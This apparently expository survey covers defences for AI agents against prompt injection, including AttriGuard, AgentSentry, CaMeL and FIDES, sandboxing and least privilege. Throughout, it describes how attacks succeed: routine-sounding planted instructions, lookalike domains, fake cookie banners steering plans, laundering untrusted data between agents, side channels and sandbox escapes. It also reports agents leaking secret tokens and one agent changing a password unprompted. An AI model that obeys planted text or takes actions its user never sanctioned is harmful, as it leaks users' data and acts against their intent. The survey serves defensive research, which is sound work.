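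Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability that it would do so if the text could inform it but not direct it. If the probability of sending the calendar falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the probability of creating the appointment falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the effect is about 0.05. Companies that sell access to models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears instead.

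None of the four fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. With the defence, the Gemini agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks, up from 58% without it, and the Llama agent completed 54%, down from 60%. Because AttriGuard runs the model again, the average task took about three times as long, rising from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 on Llama.

He and colleagues left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because the method can't handle them. In some, the attacker only wanted to influence the agent's answer, which involves no tool call. In others, the user had handed control to the document, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An attacker who can edit that list doesn't need to trick the agent, because the user has already asked it to do whatever is on the list.

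AgentSentry runs a similar comparison each time a tool returns a result. To find possible instructions, it temporarily replaces the user's request with a question about whether the text is trying to control the agent. It deletes the passages this turns up, restores the user's request and has the model choose again. None of these trial runs carries out any tool calls. For a proposed call c, the main score is

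sensitivity(c) = P(c | original text) − P(c | cleaned text)

with the user's request the same in both terms. In the tests, AgentSentry ran each version once, so the score was simply 1 if the call disappeared and 0 if it didn't. It also looks for changes over the last three tool results, because an instruction may not take effect until several steps after the agent reads it.

When AgentSentry detects an attack, the agent continues from the cleaned text instead of stopping. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that ended the task at the first alarm. Both versions blocked every attack in the test, but the version that continued completed 92% of users' tasks, compared with 55% for the version that stopped.

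Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attack in 949 cases on each of three models. By their calculation, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry intervened by mistake in 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks, and it made those tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens.

They also tested AttriGuard and got much worse results than its developers reported. Attacks succeeded 1.5% to 7.3% of the time on average, depending on the model, and AttriGuard intervened by mistake in 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks. Each defence did best in its own developers' tests, but both sets of figures may be right, because the two teams used different models and overlapping but not identical attacks.

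### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Most of the results so far come from attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could study them first. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to prevent jailbreaks, and both failed against at least 96% of attacks. The other ten were meant to prevent prompt injection.

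| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
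| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel shows the retrieved text to a model told to ignore it and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text must have interfered. MELON repeats the agent's run but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent proposes the same tool calls again, the retrieved text must have caused them. AttriGuard uses similar reasoning, so the 95% is a reason for caution about that method too.

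Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the user's request. Reminding the model of the request helps little in these cases, because the model already treats the action as part of carrying it out. Such text is also hard to detect because it resembles the procedures and reminders in ordinary office email. A detection threshold low enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

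The researchers used automated attackers and also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every defence they faced. On a selection of cases given to both, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a success if any participant broke the defence, so one person working alone might not have succeeded every time.

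The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly evaluated each one with the test from its original paper. They also describe Spotlighting as marking trusted text, whereas the original method marks or transforms untrusted text, so their result may be weak evidence about the version that encodes everything the agent retrieves. They gave the attackers ample computing power and feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, to find out whether each defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take.

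### Whether these defences still raise the cost of an attack

A defence that experts can break may still stop less skilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for this, though only as part of a broader defence. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web came from a few dozen templates, which a filter can easily learn.

Real attackers also know less than the ones in the tests. Someone who sends Ana a malicious email doesn't know what she will ask her assistant, and can't see the detector's score or the agent's reasoning. An attacker with all of that information is unlikely in practice, in the view of He and colleagues.

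Their own test gives some idea of how much protection remains. They built an automated attacker based on the one from Nasr and colleagues, told it how each defence worked, and gave it up to 200 attempts at each of 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
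| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | Llama 3.3 | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 9.8% |

The extra effort for the attacker was often small. Half of the successful attacks on MELON needed no more than about ten attempts, and half of those on PIGuard with Gemini needed no more than four or five. These figures understate the average effort because they leave out cases where the attacker never succeeded. But anyone who can sign up for the same product can practise on their own account, where they choose the request and see the result, and then send a victim only the text that worked. The attacker needs to prepare that text only once if it also works on other people's agents, as the attacks developed by CAISI's testers did across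 different settings.

AttriGuard resisted attacks best. They succeeded in four of 61 cases on Gemini and six on Llama, and raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which can look like a normal step in a search. This was the least harmful kind of failure, although a web request can carry stolen data if the attacker also controls what goes into the address.

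These low rates depend on how strong the attacker was. Against Meta SecAlign, He and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 24.6% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 96%. The cases and budgets were different, but a gap this large suggests that He and colleagues' attacker was weaker, and a stronger one might also do better against AttriGuard. He and colleagues also used a stricter form of rewriting in this test than in their main experiments, so AttriGuard's low rate and its high score for ordinary tasks come from different settings. In a trial on GPT-4.1 mini, the stricter form reduced the share of completed tasks by about three percentage points.

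Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with 36 attack variants, each aimed at a particular part of its design. Nineteen worked on an agent without the defence, and two of those still worked with it. Both supplied the wrong recipient for something the user wanted to send. Removing instructions can't prevent this, because the wrong recipient is a false fact and not an instruction. The test was less demanding than one in which an attacker can revise the same text hundreds of times.

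In a separate test, the planted text took effect only after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or was spread over several documents. AgentSentry let through 11 of 96 such attacks, while AttriGuard let through 71. AgentSentry also intervened by mistake in nine of 96 harmless tasks, more often than in the main test.

### One theft task with five setups

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compares different kinds of defences on a single task. An agent holds a secret token and is told not to send it anywhere except one trusted site. A user asks the agent to summarise a web page written by an attacker. The agent then decides once whether to send data to an address or finish with a reply. An attack counts as successful if the agent gives the token away after reading the attacker's page but not after reading a clean one. The token is fake and the tool only records what the agent tries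 to send, so nothing can leak.

GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 trials with ten kinds of openly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then described the same transfer as a routine technical requirement, and the model leaked the token in 40% of trials. They call this difference the framing gap. The success rate depended on the exact wording, ranging from 0% to 100% across five paraphrases of one attack.

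The rule protecting the token had little effect. In a repeat of the test, GPT-4o leaked the token in 32% of trials with the rule and 38% without it. A more detailed rule, which listed ways of leaking the token and forbade sending it "in any form", reduced this to zero. But when the researchers removed those three words and kept the list, the rate rose to 49%. A developer could easily make such a change without realising its effect.

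Rahman and Kim compared the defences on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, using the reworded attacks. In channel separation, the web page goes into a part of the prompt reserved for data, but the model has not had SecAlign's training.

| Setup | Trials in which the token leaked |
|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2% |
| Channel separation | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Closed list of permitted destinations | 0% |
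| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

SecAlign worked against the kind of attack it was built for. When a page contained an instruction to print a fixed phrase, the ordinary Llama model followed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign version in none. But its developers trained it to answer questions about text, not to guard a secret while using tools, and the training didn't carry over to that task. Rahman and Kim therefore don't claim that SecAlign fails at its intended job.

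The higher leak rates for SecAlign and channel separation don't show that these defences made leaks more likely. Each setup had one run of about 80 trials, and the trials reused the same few wordings, so they were far from independent. Results can also vary between runs, as in one GPT-4o test that produced 64 leaks in 160 trials the first time and 51 the next. The paper calls this a swing of about 13 points, but the difference is 13 trials, or about eight percentage points. Its claim that ordinary variation could account for the whole spread between the three weaker setups is therefore too strong, and it is safer to conclude that all three leaked often.

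The two zeros follow from the design of the setups. With a closed list of addresses, the program blocks data from being sent to any other address, even if an attack has led the model to request it. In the other setup, the planner chooses the tool call without seeing the web page. The attacker can influence only the reader, which sees the page but never has the token. The paper is inconsistent about whether the planner leaked the token once in 100 trials with openly worded attacks or not at all.

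Neither defence depended on recognising the attack. Rahman and Kim also tried a guard that searched outgoing data for the token, but it failed when the model encoded the token in a way the guard couldn't decode. The list of destinations worked regardless of encoding because it didn't depend on the data's contents.

The test conditions favoured both successful defences. The agent had no legitimate reason to send the token anywhere, so a strict list of permitted addresses didn't interfere with its task, but a real assistant may need to write to addresses that nobody listed in advance. A list also fails if a permitted site passes data on, as Microsoft's own service did in EchoLeak. The planner could ignore the page because the request for a summary already specified the task, and the agent still produced a good summary of nine out of ten clean pages. Each trial allowed only one decision, so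 the test couldn't cover an agent that tries again after a refusal or sends a secret out in pieces.

They also tried some of the reworded attacks on ChatGPT, using their own account and a fake secret, and all 48 attempts failed. With the same wordings, the GPT-4o model had leaked its token in up to 100% of trials when they used it directly. Something in the finished product prevented the leaks, but they couldn't tell from outside whether it was a filter, stricter instructions or a different model.

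## Separating planning from reading and tracking where data came from

The separate planner and reader that never leaked the token in Rahman and Kim's test resemble the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison assumed that any model that reads a stranger's text may follow the stranger's instructions, so he asked what such a model could safely do rather than how to make it trustworthy. Later systems added rules about where each piece of data may go. These systems can rule out some attacks completely, but they also stop agents from doing many ordinary tasks.

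### A model that plans and a model that reads

Willison's design has two models and an ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The program, called the controller, runs the tools and passes messages between the models. If Ana asks for a summary of her newest email, it works like this:

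1. The privileged model asks for the newest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes a reply to Ana that contains the name VAR2.
4. The controller replaces the name with the summary and shows Ana the reply.

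If the email contains a planted request for Ana's calendar, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it has no calendar tool. The privileged model has the tool but never reads the request.

Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only when the answer must come from a fixed list of categories, as in the bird-identification project, and the controller can check it against that list. Any other output must stay hidden from the privileged model because it could contain a new planted instruction. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

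The design also has a gap that he missed. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan every step from this request: find the notes, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. Nothing in the notes can add a step, but if someone has altered them, the quarantined model may return a stranger's address, or the name of a salary file instead of the budget Bob wanted. The controller then follows the plan exactly and sends private data to the wrong person.

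### How CaMeL labels data

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. For Ana's request, a simplified program might be:

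```
notes = find_notes("meeting with Bob")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_reader("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
file = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Here `ask_reader` is a call to the quarantined model. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, the term Hardy used in his solution to the confused deputy, although Hardy's capabilities were permissions to use a file. The last part of the system is a set of policies, each a Python function that checks a proposed tool call and the labels of its arguments, then allows or denies the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

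Suppose Ana, Bob and Carol can all read and edit the notes, but only Ana and Bob can read the budget. If nobody has tampered with the notes, the labels are as follows.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | The notes | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| `name` | The notes | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| `file` | The notes and the budget | Ana, Bob |

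The label on `file` includes the notes because they determined which document the program fetched.

Suppose also that the company's policy permits an email only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. Bob is allowed to read the budget, so the email goes out. If the altered notes contain a stranger's address, the interpreter stops the email because the stranger isn't allowed to read the budget. If the notes instead name the salary file, which only Ana is allowed to read, the same policy stops the email to Bob. A stricter policy could also require Ana's approval for any address that came from a file other people can edit.

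An attacker could still change the notes so that Bob receives the wrong document, but it would be one he is already allowed to read, so Ana's company would not leak anything.

The policy can also block legitimate requests, because people often ask for a document when they can't open it. If Bob doesn't yet have access to the budget, the policy blocks Ana's request even when there is no attack, and CaMeL has to ask her whether to make an exception.

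### The rule for combining labels, and FIDES

A result inherits the restrictions of everything it was computed from. If a program computes z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

origins(z) = origins(x) ∪ origins(y)

so combining data can only shorten the list of permitted readers and lengthen the list of origins. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one text open to users A, B and C and another open to B, C and D. Only B and C may read a text made from both. If the same lists show who can write to each text, all four users could have influenced the combined text.

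The rule is cautious, so a one-word answer that a model extracts from a long confidential report is as restricted as the report itself, even if the word is harmless.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that applies this rule to an agent that chooses one step at a time. The rule is much more restrictive for such an agent because the model reads its whole context window before it writes a tool call, so the call inherits the restrictions of everything in that window. After the agent has read one email from a stranger, all its later calls count as untrusted.

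FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model. If part of a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context window, FIDES stores that part and shows the model only a variable name. The model might see an email's date, for example, but only names in place of its subject and body. FIDES can then enforce two policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision.
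- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

A developer can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For example, they could require the recipient of an agent's message to come from trusted data but allow the text to come from a web search.

Some requests require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. Suppose Ana asks the agent to check her three newest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. FIDES can handle this as follows:

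1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their untrusted parts.
2. The planner has a quarantined model check for a meeting request and answer only yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading them.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice between n options at most log₂ n bits, which is too little to contain a planted instruction. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text but reject a sentence. An attacker can still put a false meeting in Ana's calendar, but can't make the planner open her files.

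Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when there was no attack, with and without policy checks. The last row is a simple average of the four settings.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
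| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding data made the checks less disruptive in three of the four settings. In the travel setting, most tools were safe to use after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance. FIDES performed worse there because GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

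Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 were possible because nothing prevented the FIDES planner from opening a hidden variable and obeying the text inside. With checks, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers had reviewed the cases by hand and discarded those that AgentDojo misjudged.

The labels made this test easier than real use. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company would have to work out for itself which fields strangers can alter. The paper is also inconsistent about how much hiding data reduces performance when there are no policy checks. The introduction reports a 6.3% loss, but the detailed results show a drop of 23.7 percentage points.

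### CaMeL's results and what the proof covers

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, only seven percentage points below the 84% solved by an undefended agent.

Others have found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, includes a test of an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The adaptation or the choice of model may partly explain the low score. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a third figure for AgentDojo, 67%.

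CaMeL also depends heavily on good documentation. The privileged model writes code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so it must know in advance what form the output will take, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL could perform reasonably.

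Even then, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points in a test on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. The average loss was 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest of the five models. This suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning, although the tasks differ from those in the original CaMeL test.

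The second model also doubles the number of model calls, by Tallam and Miller's estimate. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured token use by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their CaMeL-based agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES version sends the planner the whole history at every step, whereas CaMeL calls its planner only once.

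CaMeL's "provable" guarantee covers less than the word may suggest. Peters-Gill and colleagues divide it into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new one. The second is that every tool call must satisfy the policies. Neither part depends on how a planted instruction is worded, so rewording it hundreds of times, as the attackers did against the twelve defences in the previous section, would not add a tool call to the plan. An attacker would have to find a harmful action that the plan and the policies already allow.

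The guarantee also rests on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the user's request can be trusted, but Ana might paste in text from a website. Another is that tool descriptions can be trusted, but a malicious Model Context Protocol server could use them to pass instructions directly to the privileged model. The labels must also be correct, and the interpreter must enforce them without mistakes. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the CaMeL paper acknowledges the system's lack of formality as a limitation. "Provable" therefore means that the protection follows from the design, not that anyone has verified the code mathematically.

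### Harm that remains possible

The quarantined model's text still reaches the user. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the model produce an empty summary, so Ana might miss something important. A summary could also contain an instruction for Ana, such as a request to forward a file to an address that looks like her finance department's. If she forwards the file herself, no policy checks the email. Tallam and Miller propose scanning the agent's replies for such text, but this would again rely on a detector that an attacker can try to fool.

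Private data can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions, as in the covert channels that Microsoft described. Suppose Ana's plan fetches a public web page once for every unread message in her inbox. The page's owner can count the requests and learn how many unread messages she has. An error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value can also leak data, as can the time a step takes. Security researchers call these side channels.

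FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. Its guarantee covers private data that goes directly into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from the order of the calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, suggest narrower measures for CaMeL, such as limiting or blocking loops whose length depends on a secret. They cite earlier research on other software to support these measures, but report no tests of their own.

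Someone also has to write and update the policies. A company with hundreds of tools needs rules for all of them, and a rule that is too loose lets data out even if the interpreter works perfectly. If a rule is too strict, users have to approve so many actions that they may start approving everything without looking. Willison writes that he struggles with such policies despite two decades of work on application security. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the checks to the risk. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check, but would need full checks and strong approval to send an email or transfer money.

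Policies can also stop an agent late in a task, after it has used time and tokens. CaMeLoT, the system from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. In their example, an agent helps a security team respond to alerts and must get approval before disconnecting a computer. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could run, and a standard verification tool searches the diagram for a path that disconnects a computer without approval. If the tool finds one, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can still be checked only when the plan runs. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

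### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Tasks are hardest to secure when the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and a final response can complete it whatever the data contains. Sending Bob his document is nearly data-independent, because only the address and the file name vary. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its bank tasks.

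Many of the bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks because anyone who can alter the file could otherwise control the payments. The block is correct under the policy, but it also prevents the agent from paying the user's bill.

A planner that can't see the data may also make worse decisions. In one bank task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the dates and amounts. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the password change broke no policy, but a real user might have had an ordinary reason for the payment.

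In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend that developers stop trying to secure such agents and instead build agents for narrower jobs, in which untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six patterns, including Willison's two models and the kind of program CaMeL uses.

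| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't choose actions outside a fixed list or see their results | Affect the choice, if the attacker's text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | Tool results can't change which tools the agent calls | Change the data in those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads a document can't use harmful tools or affect how other models read other documents | Get that one document misclassified |
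| Dual model | The model with tools can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it can't use tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | Untrusted text can't change the program the model has written | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's request can't influence the answer after the system has removed it from the context window | Influence the answer through text that remains |

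The action selector gives the strongest protection because the model never reads what its actions return. It would suit a customer service chatbot that only has to link customers to their last order or the password change page. Ana's assistant couldn't use it to summarise an email, because the model would have to read the email.

Context minimisation protects against malicious users but not against malicious documents. If a customer tells a chatbot to offer a huge discount on a car, the system uses the request to look up current offers, then deletes the request before the model writes its reply.

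Map-reduce limits the damage from each document. Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly classed as an invoice and sent, but it can't make the agent send any other file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend this pattern for screening CVs. Hidden text in one candidate's CV then couldn't affect how the system reads other people's CVs, but it could still improve that candidate's own result, which was the attack David C described.

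### Extensions to screens and teams of agents

Computer-use agents look at the screen after every step to decide where to click next, but CaMeL's planner can't see the screen. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program in advance that covers what might appear. The program includes questions for a quarantined model that can see the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and a branch for each answer. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

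The paper's abstract reports that the agents retained up to 57% of the performance of the best models. This figure comes from 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 19% for a smaller model, measured with three attempts per task. Repeated attempts are reasonable in a benchmark that resets the computer each time, but in ordinary use a failed attempt may leave changes, such as edits to the wrong spreadsheet, that prevent a clean retry.

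Branches in the plan also allow a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie banners. In one attack, the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked on it and went to a site the attacker had chosen, all while following its plan. Policies do little to prevent this because a click is only a pair of coordinates, and its effect depends on what is on the screen.

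The researchers compared the screen with the web page's underlying code, which exposed the fake banner in only some types of advertisement. A second model that checked the screen had trouble distinguishing fake banners from real ones without also blocking legitimate actions. A different attack, which slightly altered an advertisement's pixels, got past both checks.

Agents that work together cause another problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data. The attack went like this:

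1. A user asks the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack.
2. The coordinator gets the applicants' details from a database agent. They include a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address, but neither agent's planner sees it.
3. The coordinator has its quarantined model summarise the details, then puts the summary into a request to a third agent, which sends messages.
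4. The third agent treats this request as its user's instructions, so its planner reads the planted text and adds an email to the outside address.

Each agent kept to its own plan, but the coordinator had turned untrusted data into a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that in any team with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can call their tools in any order and pass results from one to the next.

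The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that agents send one another into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering.

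The benchmark uses fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defence, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of how often a skilled attacker could exploit the gap. A team that already uses CaMeL would lose little by adding the fix, which reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

Coding agents are harder to protect this way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of their six patterns, the dual model, to software engineering. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that fails its tests. The right change depends on error messages and on code that other people wrote, so the planner can't decide on it in advance. If the quarantined model reads this material and writes the fix, the fix inherits the untrusted label. A strict policy would stop the agent from running the fix, even to test it. A looser policy would let it run code that an attacker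 may have influenced, and the labels can't limit what that code does once it runs.

All results for CaMeL, FIDES and their extensions come from benchmarks and laboratory demonstrations, not from products in everyday use. Google and Microsoft have released code for their systems, which other researchers have used and adapted, but in July 2025 Tallam and Miller still described CaMeL as an academic prototype. Benchmarks also can't show whether a company could maintain the policies for years or whether its employees would read each approval request before accepting it.

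## Limiting what a misled agent can do

It is hard to protect coding agents by separating planning from reading, but developers can still limit the damage if an attacker misleads one. They can narrow the agent's permissions, isolate the code it runs, restrict where it can send data, handle its output safely and require approval for risky actions. Each limit prevents only some kinds of harm.

### Permissions for a single task

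Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its current task. An assistant summarising a user's newest email needs to read only that message. If its login also lets it send mail, delete messages or open older correspondence, an instruction planted in the email can make the assistant do any of these things.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes a way to grant permissions task by task:

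1. When a user asks for something, the system creates a task token, which identifies the user, the agent and the purpose of the work.
2. The software around the agent exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one service and one kind of action.
3. The service checks that the credential covers the requested action.
4. The permission expires when the task ends.

OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the context window. If the model has never seen a password, planted text can't make it write that password into a web address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this arrangement in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. The user's passwords stay in the computer's password store, and the environment where the agent's code runs gets a separate, weaker token for each session.

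Hiding a credential from the agent prevents theft but not misuse, because the software still supplies the credential whenever the agent makes a permitted call. The agent is therefore still a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. If a user's task requires sending mail, a planted instruction can make the agent send a different message before the permission expires. Access may also continue after the agent is stopped, because a service may already have issued another token that stays valid.

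Permissions are also a crude way to express what a user wants. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and notices that a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, so it could renew the subscription even though nobody has authorised the company to enter a new contract. An attacker could exploit this by sending an email about a lapsing subscription.

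Some agents need a credential that the model can read, for example, when a coding agent tests a program that uses a cloud service. Willison suggests giving such agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

### Why a sandbox needs two kinds of isolation

According to Anthropic, a coding agent needs a sandbox that restricts both the files its code can reach and the network addresses it can contact. Without the network restriction, a misled agent could read the keys its user needs to log in to other computers and send them to an attacker. Without the file restriction, it could escape from the sandbox, for example by adding a command to the settings file that many command shells run whenever the user opens a new terminal window. The command could then run outside the sandbox with full network access.

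According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses the program bubblewrap to enforce file limits and another program, socat, to send network traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that can refuse connections. By default, commands can read files, write only inside the project folder and make no network connections. Because commands can read so much, protection against theft depends mainly on the network limit. The agent could send anything it can read to any destination the user permits.

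The sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in file tools, Model Context Protocol servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's computer. Bolin described a similar gap in Codex. Users can close the gap in Claude Code by running the whole program inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). A misled agent can still damage the project, because it needs permission to change the code.

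File limits are also easy to get wrong. A permitted folder may contain a shortcut to a file elsewhere on the computer. If the program checks only the shortcut's location before following it, the agent can reach a file it shouldn't. The program has to find the file's real location and check that.

Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable. Anthropic at first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Isolation also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic's substitute is a log that administrators can retrieve afterwards, which doesn't provide live monitoring.

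Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. This protects the user's computer from the agent's code, but the agent can still read and change files in any folder the user has connected.

### Permitted destinations and the Cowork theft

A proxy can enforce an allow-list of destinations by blocking connections to any other address. In one of the attacks Rahman and Kim tested, the attacker's address began with the trusted site's name but belonged to a different domain. GPT-4o sent its secret token there in 70% of trials. A proxy that compares complete site names would have blocked all of these requests, but one that only checks whether the address contains the trusted name would have let them through.

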